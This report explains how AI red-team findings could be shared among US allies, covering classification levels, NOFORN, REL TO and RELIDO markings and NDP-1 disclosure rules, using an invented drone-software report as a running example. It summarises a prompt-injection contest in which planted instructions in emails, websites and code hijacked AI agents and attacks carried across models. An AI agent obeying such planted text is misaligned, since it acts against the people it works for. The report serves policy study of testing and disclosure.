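# Sharing AI Red-Team Reports Among Allies: Release Markings, Foreign Disclosure and the Risk of Leaks

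## What an AI red-team report contains and why allies ask for it

An AI red-team report records what happened when testers, acting as adversaries, tried to make an AI system fail. Governments commission these reports on systems they use or are thinking of buying, from chatbots in military hospitals to software that finds vehicles in drone video. The owner uses the report to find what needs repair. An ally who runs a similar system could use it the same way, but an enemy could use it to plan an attack on either system.

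The obvious readers of such a report are allies that have long shared secrets. The Five Eyes, which US documents abbreviate as FVEY, is the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, is a military alliance of 32 European and North American countries that agree to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Belonging to either group does not by itself entitle a government to see another member's test results.

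### Red-team tests and other tests

In a red-team test, people or programs act as an adversary and try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified computer systems. The paper's working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled environment and with the developer's help.

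An ordinary performance test measures how well a system copes with the conditions its users expect. Testers might run a drone's image software over thousands of pictures taken in different weather and count the vehicles it finds. The test may show that the count drops in fog, but it does not show how the software would perform against an adversary who studies it and adapts. In March 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, advertised SABER, a program to build a red team for battlefield AI. The notice, which appears in OrangeSlices AI's *DARPA BAA*, distinguishes natural losses of performance, which occur when field conditions differ from the training data, from deliberate manipulation, which researchers had demonstrated as early as 2014.

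A performance test score is an average over cases that nobody picked to make the system fail, so a good score is weak evidence of how the system will hold up against an opponent. Red-team results depend on how hard and how cleverly the testers tried, so a low failure rate may only mean that the red team ran out of time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran into this problem when it studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It concluded that evaluations have to adapt, because red-teaming can still find weaknesses in systems whose makers have already dealt with known attacks.

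Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix than flaws in conventional software, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). A typical software vulnerability is an isolated mistake, such as a badly configured access control, and engineers can often remove it with a small change to the code. AI models fail in ways that people do not predict, and it is often hard to work out afterward why. Many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier gets them wrong, but they have made little progress against them.

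Sinha and colleagues point out that ordinary computing also has unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, so the difference is one of degree. It still matters a good deal for sharing, because a report on a conventional bug loses most of its danger once users install the patch, while one on an AI weakness may stay dangerous for as long as the system, or anything built like it, remains in service.

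Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, which may not be the AI model, so Sinha and colleagues want red teams to test the model together with the software around it. Majumdar and colleagues also include the organization and the people who use it. A thorough report on a military system would cover sensors, data links and operating procedures as well as the model, and more than one agency or company might have a say in who reads it.

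### An invented report and the layers of a finding

Since real military examples are so scarce, an invented one has to stand in for them. Suppose that a US defense agency has red-teamed the image-recognition software on a reconnaissance drone. The software marks vehicles in the video so that an operator on the ground can look at them. The report, its figures and the rival state in it are all made up. It has five paragraphs:

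1. **The weakness.** The software misses disguised vehicles.
2. **The effect.** Detection falls from 92% of vehicles to 41%.
3. **The method.** How the testers caused this.
4. **The intelligence.** What a rival state knows about the weakness.
5. **The fix.** What the developer and the operators should change.

The figures in paragraph 2 mean that the disguise increases the number of vehicles the software misses about sevenfold, from 8 in 100 to 59 in 100.

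The type of system, at least, is realistic. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two test targets: a drone with color and thermal cameras, and a ground vehicle with color cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on multiple sensors, so a real report of this kind would probably be longer and would have to distinguish disguises that fool one camera from those that fool both.

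A finding is one weakness in a red-team report, together with whatever the report contains about its effect, method and fix. It comes apart into layers, and a reader who has one layer does not necessarily have the others:

| Layer | What a reader learns | Place in the drone report |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That the system has this weakness | Paragraph 1 |
| Rate | How often the weakness causes failure | Paragraph 2 |
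| Trigger | How the testers made it happen | Paragraph 3 |
| Reproducing material | The images, prompts or code that make it happen again | Not in the five paragraphs; a real report might put it in an annex |
| Fix | What removes or reduces the weakness | Paragraph 5 |

Somebody who knows only that the weakness exists knows where to look but still has to work out how to exploit it, which takes much more skill than using the material for reproducing the attack. The fix is the part of the report an ally most obviously needs, but sharing it is seldom harmless. A competent engineer who reads that the developer retrained the software on a certain kind of image can guess what used to fool it.

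Paragraph 4 doesn't belong to any of the layers, since it concerns the rival and not the software. An allied engineer could repair a drone without reading it. It could still be the most secret part of the document, because the rival might work out from it how the United States got the information.

### When a weakness becomes a secret

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification for US government secrets. Officials mark information Confidential if they can reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. Only authorized officials may make the original decision to classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The government must also own or control the information or have had it produced.

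The information must also belong to one of eight categories. One covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects, plans" and protection services that relate to national security. The first three paragraphs of the drone report fit that description almost word for word. Another category covers weapons systems and military operations, and another covers intelligence sources and methods, where paragraph 4 would belong.

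An official may classify a finding that fits a category only if they also expect its disclosure to cause damage they can describe. The order forbids classification when there is significant doubt about the need for it. No finding may stay classified indefinitely. If the official cannot name an earlier end date, the limit is usually ten years, which the official can extend to 25. Contractors often do the testing. Under the order, a contractor who writes something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

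Under one provision, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that itself meets the standard for classification. For example, fifty minor findings about related image models might together reveal a sensitive pattern, even if none is sensitive alone. A shared allied database could therefore become classified even if every contribution was unclassified when submitted.

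The Congressional Research Service (2025), which works for Congress, still treated the 2009 order as current in December 2025, and no replacement appears to have been published since. *The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) recounts that a new classification order followed nearly every change of party in the White House in the second half of the twentieth century. But the first Trump administration did not issue one, and the Biden administration had not done so by February 2023.

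Officials use release markings, which are separate from the classification level, to show a report's releasability, meaning which foreign governments may read it. A Secret report may be open to four allies while a report with a lower classification is closed to all of them.

### Why an ally would want the report, and why the owner might refuse

An ally might fly the same drone or have bought image software from the same company. An ally that owns neither might still depend on the results, as when its commander moves troops based on American video. The 41% in paragraph 2 is useful to that commander even without the method or the fix, because the commander then knows that a road may not be empty even if the picture shows nothing on it.

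An ally with different software has a weaker claim to see the report, and how much weaker depends on whether an attack on one system tends to work on another. The best public evidence comes from commercial language models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the emails, websites or code that the agents read. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. Some families of attack often worked across different models and tasks. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold.

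Nobody has shown publicly that military image software behaves like this. If it does, a report on a well-defended American system would be most useful to an ally with a weaker system, and just as useful to anyone who wanted to attack that ally.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) argues that governments should share sensitive AI test results with each other because a dangerous advance in one region can create risk in another. It recommends that government AI institutes tell each other about early signs of such advances, classifying the information if necessary and sending it only to institutes that can protect it. The paper is about the capabilities of new commercial models, and its argument applies only partly to weaknesses. A warning that a model is becoming good at hacking mainly helps the recipient prepare, whereas the method paragraph of the drone report also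 shows how to defeat the drone.

The owner's most serious reason for refusing is therefore the risk of exposure. Every additional reader might leak the report or lose it to a spy, and if the fix is not ready, the drones already flying are still vulnerable. The owner may also want to protect the intelligence in paragraph 4, or may have promised the manufacturer confidentiality.

Other reasons for withholding the report are less creditable. The agency may have told its allies that the drone works well. The manufacturer may be trying to sell the drone to the government asking for the report, in competition with that country's own industry, and would not want the 41% figure to circulate.

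The 2009 White House order forbids officials to classify information in order to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but this gives an ally only limited protection. The order gives no foreign government a right to read anything. People who lawfully hold a document may challenge its classification, but that excludes an ally that has never received the report. A real weakness in a military system will also usually qualify for classification on legitimate grounds, so an official who wants to avoid embarrassment can usually cite a permitted reason. The ally therefore cannot tell whether a refusal to share the report is prudent or self-serving.

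### How little is public

Secrecy is only part of the reason why the public record on military AI is thin. There may not be many reports to keep secret. DARPA describes the ability to test fielded military AI against adversaries as limited, and the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown." Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA's own news service|DARPA

 that no well-developed capability exists for assessing deployed battlefield systems of this kind. The agency was still paying companies to build one in February 2026, when, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), it awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract. Classified tests may well exist that these public statements leave out.

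In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of a trial in which a nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, organized a red-team test of language models for summarizing clinical notes and for a medical advice chatbot. More than 200 people, including clinicians, took part and compared three popular models, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reports that the testers found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases." An allied medical service could learn from that total that it should test its own chatbot, but could not use it to repair anything.

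The hijacking contest is the fuller example. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), helped publish a public paper that gives success rates and describes in general terms which attacks carried over between models. CAISI was also to receive the contest data, including the strategies participants had submitted, which is much closer to the exact inputs that make an attack work.

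Since mid-2026, the publication of such reports has become less certain. In June the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) called for a classified process to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. A letter that month from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. In November an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that the center, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

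The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, still publishes some of its work, but this seems to be mostly about testing methods and other countries' models. In July it issued *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model. NIST's publication list also includes items on another Chinese model released in August and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. An ally that wants to know where American systems fail will mostly have to ask, and the answer will depend first on the report's release markings.

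## What the release markings NOFORN and REL TO mean

On an American document, the release marking comes after the classification level and a double slash. A report headed SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR is Secret, and the United States has approved it for release to Britain. A report headed SECRET//NOFORN has the same classification level but cannot be released to any foreign country, including Britain.

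### The four markings

US intelligence agencies take their definitions from ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a policy guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates them. There are four markings:

- **NOFORN** (not releasable to foreign nationals). Nobody may disclose or release the information in any form to foreign governments, international organizations, coalition partners or other foreign entities unless the agency that produced it consents first. This is the most restrictive of the four.
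- **REL TO** (authorized for release to). The United States has decided that the listed countries or organizations may have the information. Release to anyone else needs the consent of the agency that produced it.
- **RELIDO** (releasable by information disclosure official). The agency that produced the information leaves the decision to a senior disclosure official. Nobody has yet approved a release.
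- **DISPLAY ONLY**. The listed countries may see the information but may not keep a copy, on paper or electronically.

The agency that produced a NOFORN report can still agree to a particular foreign release. REL TO means that an official has already approved release to the listed recipients, either under a standing arrangement with the ally or as a one-off. The list after REL TO always begins with USA, followed by three-letter country codes in alphabetical order and then codes for groups, such as FVEY or NATO.

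In these rules, "disclosure" means showing or telling, and "release" means handing over a copy to keep. An allied engineer who sees the method paragraph of a red-team report on a screen for ten minutes can probably remember the idea behind the attack, but nobody can memorize several thousand altered images. DISPLAY ONLY would therefore protect the material needed to reproduce an attack much better than it would protect the fact that the weakness exists.

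### Secret but releasable, unclassified but closed

A highly classified document can be easier to share than a less classified one. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, draws on more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and experts. One official from a Five Eyes country said that sharing often works better at Top Secret than at Secret because the partners have long exchanged intercepted communications.

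An unclassified document can also be closed to every ally. For example, the marking guide of the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) includes a sample unclassified document in the category of naval nuclear propulsion, with the release marking NOFORN.

### Documents with no release marking

Many classified documents have no release marking at all. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016) requires one on finished analysis that an agency distributes to outside readers, but not on internal or administrative documents. An official who finds an unmarked intelligence document should follow the terms on which the producing agency supplied it. If those terms are unknown, the official goes by the document's date, its source and its other markings:

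| Unmarked classified intelligence | How to handle it |
|---|---|
| Created on or after June 28, 2010, with no other restriction | As RELIDO |
| Created on or after June 28, 2010, with another restriction | As NOFORN |
| Created before June 28, 2010 | As NOFORN |
| Supplied by a foreign government | As NOFORN |

"Another restriction" means a marking such as one for a special access program, nuclear weapons information or limited distribution. Codewords that control access to sensitive intelligence sources do not count if they are the only extra marking. So a disclosure official can, in principle, decide whether to release a recent unmarked report without going back to the agency that wrote it.

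Under the rule in the last row of the table, a paper that Britain gave to the United States can become NOFORN, and so on its face closed to the British, because nobody recorded what Britain would allow. A foreign intelligence official told Byman that information from the official's own service was later labeled NOFORN. Byman offers this as an example of excessive caution, but whoever applied the label may have been following the rule.

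Military information that is not intelligence comes under different rules. According to *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022), classified military information, meaning information that originates with the Defense Department or someone working for it, falls under the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which sets out what the United States may give to which governments. ODNI's marking requirements do not bind departments outside the intelligence community, and the Pentagon had not adopted RELIDO when Corbett and Danoy wrote.

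An unmarked Secret report from a military test office is therefore not RELIDO by default, and whoever holds it cannot show it to an ally until someone with the authority approves it for foreign release.

However, an intelligence analyst who copies a paragraph of the test report into a finished analysis must give that paragraph a release marking, using the table above unless the test office has specified otherwise. The same sentence about the drone could therefore be marked RELIDO in the analyst's paper and unmarked in the original.

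### Whether a test office may use NOFORN at all

A test office may not have the authority to write NOFORN across a report on how to hide vehicles from an American drone, though it would be natural to do so.

ODNI's guidance covers only intelligence and intelligence-related information. Outside that field, Pentagon guidance has limited NOFORN to a short list, mostly naval nuclear propulsion information and the NDP-1 document itself. The DoD CUI Program's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, which covers unclassified documents, lists the same items, plus unclassified intelligence and a category of unclassified nuclear information. It does not list test results or weaknesses in weapons.

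The governing text for classified documents is Volume 2 of DoDM 5200.01, the Pentagon's information security manual, which dates from February 2012. It still seems to be in use, since STIG Viewer's *Traditional Security Checklist* (2025), a copy of a checklist for military security inspections, cites it. But an amendment may have changed its rule on NOFORN, so a test office would have to check the amended text before relying on it.

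If the restriction still holds, most of the drone report doesn't qualify for NOFORN. The Pentagon directive that Corbett and Danoy quote defines military intelligence as information of a military character "pertaining to foreign nations." Paragraphs 1, 2, 3 and 5 are about an American drone and come from an American office's tests of it, so they aren't intelligence by that definition. They also have nothing to do with ship reactors or the disclosure policy, so the test office should leave NOFORN off them.

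Paragraph 4 is intelligence about what the rival state knows. If the agency that supplied it marked it NOFORN, the test office has to copy the marking along with the text.

The marking would be harder to decide if an intelligence agency had tested software that its own analysts use to search satellite pictures. The agency could reasonably argue that the vague phrase "intelligence-related" covers the whole report, which would allow it to mark every paragraph NOFORN. Two reports on much the same weakness could then have different markings because different agencies did the testing.

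Military information stays closed to allies until someone approves its release, even if the paragraph containing it isn't marked NOFORN. Leaving the marking off only allows a disclosure official to consider an ally's request on its merits, with no earlier refusal written on the page.

The test office can also keep foreigners out with a distribution statement, a lettered code, often used on Pentagon technical documents, for who may have a copy. Another of DCSA's samples, for controlled technical information, has statement C, which limits a document to US government agencies and their contractors and so excludes an allied air force. A red-team report on drone software would be an obvious candidate for such a statement.

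### Marking the drone report

Agencies mark each portion of a classified document separately. A portion is usually a paragraph, but titles, tables, pictures and bullet points also count. The mark goes in parentheses before the text, with S for Secret, C for Confidential and NF for NOFORN. The banner line at the top and bottom of the page combines the highest classification of any portion with the most restrictive release marking.

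Suppose that Australia and Britain fly the same drone as the United States. Japan has bought the same image software for a different aircraft. Canada and New Zealand own neither, but their commanders sometimes rely on American video. The middle column below shows the report as the test office writes it, and the right-hand column shows it after officials have considered each paragraph for release.

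| Paragraph | As first written | After release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The weakness | (S) | (S//REL TO USA, JPN, FVEY) |
| 2. The effect | (S) | (S//REL TO USA, JPN, FVEY) |
| 3. The method | (S) | (S//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR) |
| 4. The intelligence | (S//NF) | (S//NF) |
| 5. The fix | (C) | (C//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR, JPN) |
| **Banner** | **SECRET//NOFORN** | **SECRET//NOFORN** |

The banners follow the table in ODNI's manual for combining different markings. Paragraph 4 alone makes the banner NOFORN in both columns. Officials have approved four of the five paragraphs for release to at least two allies, but the report as a whole still cannot be shared with any ally.

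Without paragraph 4, the banner becomes a REL TO list of the countries that appear on every remaining paragraph's list. For this purpose, the manual lets officials expand FVEY into its member countries. Paragraphs 1 and 2 are then open to Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand, paragraph 5 to Australia, Britain and Japan, and paragraph 3 only to Australia and Britain. Only those two allies are on every list, so the banner reads SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR. Canada may read two paragraphs and Japan three, but neither may have the complete report.

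A report can also become NOFORN even if none of its paragraphs is marked NOFORN. If only Britain could see the method and only Japan could see the fix, no ally would be on both lists, and the banner would be NOFORN. One unmarked paragraph or one RELIDO paragraph among REL TO paragraphs has the same effect. RELIDO exists to make release easier, but the banner has to show who may read the entire document, and nobody has yet approved any country for the RELIDO paragraph.

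Of the 27 combinations in the manual's table, 19 end in NOFORN. Some combinations are more common than others, so this isn't the share of documents that end up closed. But it does mean that an official who wants a releasable report has to mark every paragraph correctly, because a single omission is enough to close it. A foreign intelligence officer told Byman that a four-star general can order everything released, and then someone in another office "sees a missing label and kills it."

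A DISPLAY ONLY paragraph restricts the whole document in a similar way. If the agency let Australia and Britain look at paragraph 3 but not keep it, the report without paragraph 4 would be DISPLAY ONLY for those two countries. They could not keep even the paragraph on the fix.

The banner does not change the marks on individual paragraphs. With paragraph 4 back in the report, paragraphs 1 and 2 are still releasable to Canada, and an official can extract them for a separate version. The official needs the paragraph marks to do this. In 2014 the office that oversees classification allowed intelligence agencies to leave portion marks off complex technical diagrams, models, simulations and raw mission data until June 2017. The annexes of an AI test report would contain a lot of this material. Under the waiver, an agency had to add the missing marks before sending a document beyond the unit that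 normally worked on the subject.

The rule on compilations applies to release markings as well as classification, so a database may be closed to the Five Eyes even if every finding in it is releasable to them. The classifier then has to attach instructions explaining when the items count as a controlled compilation.

### Findings that are not classified

Many red-team findings will not be damaging enough to classify. An agency may still have to protect them as controlled unclassified information (CUI), the US category for unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to safeguard. A weakness in a hospital chatbot might qualify as CUI.

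The National Archives' *CUI Registry* includes all four intelligence markings among the release markings for controlled unclassified information (CUI), although only agencies that may use RELIDO on classified intelligence may put it on CUI. Anyone who holds a document needs approval from the agency that designated the information as CUI before adding any of these markings, so a contractor that has tested a chatbot cannot add NOFORN on its own initiative.

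Other CUI markings exclude allies without mentioning foreigners. FED ONLY limits a document to federal employees and US military personnel, and FEDCON adds contractors. An allied officer would normally belong to none of these groups, and so could not read a report with either marking.

NOFORN on CUI keeps out everyone who is not a US citizen. According to the DoD CUI Program, that includes permanent residents, even though US law counts them as "U.S. persons." A dual citizen may see NOFORN information if one of the citizenships is American and the person is working for the US government. This could be awkward for AI work, because a software engineer with a green card might have written the drone's image model and still be unable to read a NOFORN paragraph about its flaws.

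To improve sharing, the same Pentagon page advises staff to consider REL TO before using NOFORN. The advice doesn't always seem to work. One foreign official told Byman about seeing CUI marked NOFORN. Some of those documents may have been intelligence or nuclear information, for which the marking is allowed. A single recollection is also not much evidence either way.

CUI without a release marking is more open than a classified report without one. According to DCSA, anyone with an authorized lawful government purpose may have access, though this does not permit publication. The wording does not exclude foreigners, but an American official would still need to accept an ally's purpose as lawful, and even then company confidentiality or export controls might restrict access.

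### NOFORN by default

Critics say officials use NOFORN much more often than they need to. Byman's interviewees described it as essentially the default, applied even when the information would not expose a sensitive source. Sean Corbett and James Danoy reach much the same conclusion from their own experience in US intelligence. Corbett, a retired British air vice-marshal, spent two years there trying to improve sharing, and Danoy was the US national intelligence manager for Europe.

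Part of their explanation is the rules, which are numerous, old and in places contradictory, and which agencies review one at a time. A busy analyst who can't reconcile them will choose the safe option. Asking for release also takes time. The guidance gives agencies seven working days to answer a routine request, and a US official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month."

Incentives also encourage officials to overuse NOFORN. An official who shares something improperly risks punishment and, in rare cases, prosecution, while one who applies NOFORN too often faces no penalty. The Pentagon has also treated disclosure as a secondary task. Many of the people who handle it are analysts with other duties and minimal training who, as Corbett and Danoy put it, often have no real capacity to take it on.

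Several official policies already favor sharing. ODNI strongly encourages agencies to use RELIDO. A Pentagon directive revised in November 2020 requires officials who classify intelligence to draft it "with a presumption of release." If officials still usually choose NOFORN, another general instruction to share more is unlikely to change much.

It is uncertain how many documents carry NOFORN without good reason, because neither study counts documents. Corbett and Danoy report that everyone they interviewed strongly favored sharing, and Byman acknowledges that his questions often focused on problems. He also cites their paper repeatedly, so the two studies are not independent. They are good evidence that experienced people find the system obstructive, but weaker evidence of how common unnecessary NOFORN markings are.

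Corbett and Danoy want to reverse the default, so that intelligence is releasable to the Five Eyes unless an official can justify NOFORN. They point to Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation, where every finished report starts out releasable to the Five Eyes and a tighter marking needs a strong justification and very senior approval. Byman makes a similar proposal but adds a deadline, after which a NOFORN document without additional codewords would automatically become releasable if nobody had made a decision.

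Both also want NOFORN to stop applying, entirely or almost entirely, to Five Eyes staff who work inside US intelligence agencies. Corbett and Danoy would do this by giving those staff the privileges and obligations of dual citizens during their posting. That would fit the existing rule fairly well, since dual citizens working for the US government can already see NOFORN information.

The Australian example may not apply well to the United States. According to a 2017 report that Byman cites, the United States supplied 90% of the intelligence that Australia received through the Five Eyes. A country that depends this much on its partners has a strong reason to share its own reports freely, and it probably has fewer expensive collection systems to lose. The United States gives much more intelligence than it gets, and it could lose a satellite program worth billions of dollars because of a leak.

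Byman also sets out the case for caution. The extremist groups that dominated intelligence work after 2001 had little ability to penetrate allied governments, whereas China and Russia have capable intelligence services that are actively trying. All five members of the Five Eyes have had serious security failures. The agency that collected the information is usually best placed to judge how much damage a leak would do, which is a reason to let it decide what to share. Byman accepts that his reforms would lead to mistakes, "possibly grievous ones," but argues that missing opportunities by sharing too little probably does more harm.

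Byman's argument is about intelligence, and it is less convincing for red-team findings. Intelligence reports are sensitive largely because they can expose a source. Once an editor has removed references to the source, the conclusion is often fairly safe to share, so Byman would then drop NOFORN from most finished intelligence for trusted partners. This would work well for paragraph 4 of the drone report, but in paragraph 3 the content itself is dangerous. Even if an editor deleted the testers' names, the test site and the date, a reader would still know how to hide a vehicle from the drone.

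A Five Eyes default would be hard to defend for that paragraph while the drones remain unrepaired. It would be much easier to accept for paragraphs 1 and 2, because they warn an ally's commander about the problem without explaining how to cause it.

### A marking that followed policy

In a directive dated July 20, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, as Director of National Intelligence, made all information about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations NOFORN, according to Meduza's *U.S. stops sharing intelligence on Russia–Ukraine talks with Five Eyes allies* (2025). The Five Eyes partners lost access to everything on the subject that was not already public. CBS News made the directive public on August 21, according to Kyiv Independent's *Trump's intelligence chief ordered halt to intelligence sharing on Russia-Ukraine peace talks* (2025). Ukrinform's *U.S. intelligence community ordered not to share information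 on Russia-Ukraine negotiations* also cites CBS. All three accounts therefore rely on one report, which was based on unnamed US intelligence sources.

If the report is right, the order covered information about the talks regardless of its source. A diplomat's note of a meeting and an intercepted phone call would both have become NOFORN if they concerned the talks. According to Meduza, the order did not cover operational military intelligence, including the data that the United States gives Ukraine for its defense. Some of that data presumably comes from satellites and intercepts, which are among the most sensitive U.S. sources, so an order meant to protect sources would be unlikely to exclude it.

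Gabbard may still have had a security reason, because a leak about negotiating positions could have damaged the talks. But that risk came from the subject and American policy toward it, and would have been the same whichever agency had collected the information. Partners who had been trusted for decades lost access to intelligence on this subject, though nobody had publicly accused them of mishandling anything.

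An order like this could close paragraph 4 of the drone report to allies overnight. It would not by itself apply to the four paragraphs the test office wrote, because the Director of National Intelligence sets the release rules for intelligence, and NDP-1 governs the release of the Pentagon's findings about its own drone.

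## Who decides whether an ally may see a report

The National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which governs the sharing of classified military information, follows a 1971 memorandum from the Nixon administration. The memorandum allows disclosure only where the United States gains a clearly defined advantage, according to *How Should the U.S. Military Share Secrets?* (Radin, 2022).

NDP-1 is not public, but other Pentagon documents repeat many of its rules. The Department of the Navy's *Foreign Disclosure Manual* (2007) covers them in detail. Some of the manual's procedures may have changed since then, but its account of the basic rules largely matches that of a newer textbook chapter, *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*. The chapter comes from the Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU), a Pentagon school for officials who work on arms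 sales and military aid.

### Eight categories and a classified chart

NDP-1 divides classified military information into eight categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Organization, training and employment of forces | General tactics and doctrine |
| 2. Military materiel and munitions | Equipment in production or in service, and how to operate and maintain it |
| 3. Applied research and development | Equipment still in development, including engineering data |
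| 4. Production | Designs, specifications and manufacturing methods |
| 5. Combined operations, planning and readiness | What allies need for particular joint operations and exercises |
| 6. US order of battle | American forces in a particular area |
| 7. North American defense | Plans, programs and equipment for defending the continent |
| 8. Military intelligence | Military information about foreign countries |

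A classified annex gives the highest classification level that a military department may disclose to each country in each category of information. For example, a country might qualify for Secret information about equipment in service but only Confidential information about equipment in development. A document within these limits still needs a separate disclosure decision.

Allies cannot consult the annex, because American officials may not show it to any foreigner. Navy officials also need special approval to discuss with a foreigner US disclosure policy toward any country, including the foreigner's own. A British officer who wants the drone report cannot check in advance whether Britain qualifies for it.

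### Five conditions for disclosure

If a document is below the ceiling, an official may approve its disclosure only if five conditions hold. DSCU lists them as follows:

1. The disclosure is consistent with American foreign policy and security objectives.
2. A leak would not create an unreasonable risk to the US position in military technology or operations.
3. The recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States does.
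4. The United States will gain at least as much as the information is worth.
5. The disclosure includes only what its purpose requires.

The Navy's manual has a looser rule on benefits, requiring only a "clearly defined benefit," which could be information in return, an advantage from a joint project, or a stronger ally. A Navy official could easily argue that the United States benefits if British drones stop missing vehicles, since the two countries often fight together. It would be much harder to show that this benefit is worth at least as much as the report, because there is no obvious way to measure either. Radin objects that the stricter wording treats sharing as a trade, when sharing is often valuable because it maintains the relationship as a whole.

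### Who has the authority to approve

The Secretary of Defense delegates disclosure authority to the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force and to some other Pentagon officials. Each appoints a senior official to oversee disclosure, who can delegate limited authority to individual commands. The officials who make decisions at this level are usually called foreign disclosure officers (FDOs), though the Navy's manual calls them designated disclosure authorities. A delegation letter for a particular program lists the categories and classification levels of information they may disclose, and the limits that apply.

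According to Radin, military officers need approval from a foreign disclosure officer (FDO) before they share documents or spoken information with foreign counterparts, even if senior leaders have ordered the meeting and the visitors are British or Australian. The Army seems to make an exception in some circumstances for oral or visual disclosure, in which the visitors don't receive a copy.

If a request exceeds a country's ceiling or fails one of the conditions, the department must refuse it or ask for an exception. The National Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC) decides whether to grant exceptions. Its permanent members represent the State Department, the Secretary of Defense, the three military departments and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Others, including the Director of National Intelligence, vote when an issue directly concerns them. A member must sponsor each request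 for an exception, normally the department that developed the system. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense can also grant exceptions on their own.

Exceptions can also be made for countries that are not allies. Between 2007 and 2011, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency requested three so that it could disclose classified information about missile-defense flight tests to Russia, according to *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017). The committee agreed each time, but allowed only oral and visual disclosure under controlled conditions. Russia sent people to the tests in 2007 and 2010. The agency did not invite Russia to the last test, in August 2011, so it disclosed nothing on that occasion.

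These cases are a useful comparison for AI red-team reports because they also involved tests of a sensitive military system, and the committee had to decide how much outsiders could learn. But visitors to a flight test can watch an interceptor hit its target without learning how to make it miss, while a visitor who watched the drone's software overlook a disguised vehicle would see a disguise that works against it.

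### A British request for the drone report

Suppose that the invented drone belongs to the US Navy, that a Navy office ran the test, and that Britain wants the report.

Britain may not know there is anything to ask for. NDP-1 requires officials to avoid creating a false impression that the United States is willing to share classified information. Before they discuss a possible project with an ally, they need authority to disclose the most highly classified information the project will eventually involve. The Navy generally won't release even a list of classified publications unless every title is approved for disclosure. Radin calls the general problem a Catch-22, because officials may not be able to reveal enough to explain why cooperation would be valuable.

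If Britain hears about the test, it can send a request through its embassy in Washington or through American officials posted to London. Under the Navy's manual, staff must return requests that come through unofficial channels, so a British engineer who emails a friend in the test office should not get the report that way. If the friend is a contractor, they also cannot approve disclosures.

The FDO first has to establish who owns the information, because the Navy may disclose only its own. The Navy owns every paragraph except paragraph 4, which belongs to the intelligence agency that supplied it. If the report includes the manufacturer's trade secrets, such as how it trained the software, the manufacturer normally has to consent as well. If the Army had helped run the test, it would also have to agree.

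The four Navy paragraphs probably belong in Category 2, because the drone is already in service. A report on a prototype would belong in Category 3, where Britain's ceiling might be lower. Source code is harder to share because the manual puts it in Category 4, where officials need an exception to disclose any classified information. Britain might therefore get paragraph 5, which describes the fix, but not the classified code that implements it.

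The manual also restricts information about the "capabilities, limitations, or vulnerabilities" of American forces, weapons and sensors if a potential adversary could use it to develop countermeasures. This rule seems to cover red-team findings almost by definition. To release such information, a local FDO needs special approval from or through the Navy's International Programs Office, which oversees disclosure for the whole department. The rule clearly covers paragraph 3. It probably covers paragraph 1 too, because an adversary who learns that the software misses disguised vehicles knows to work on disguises.

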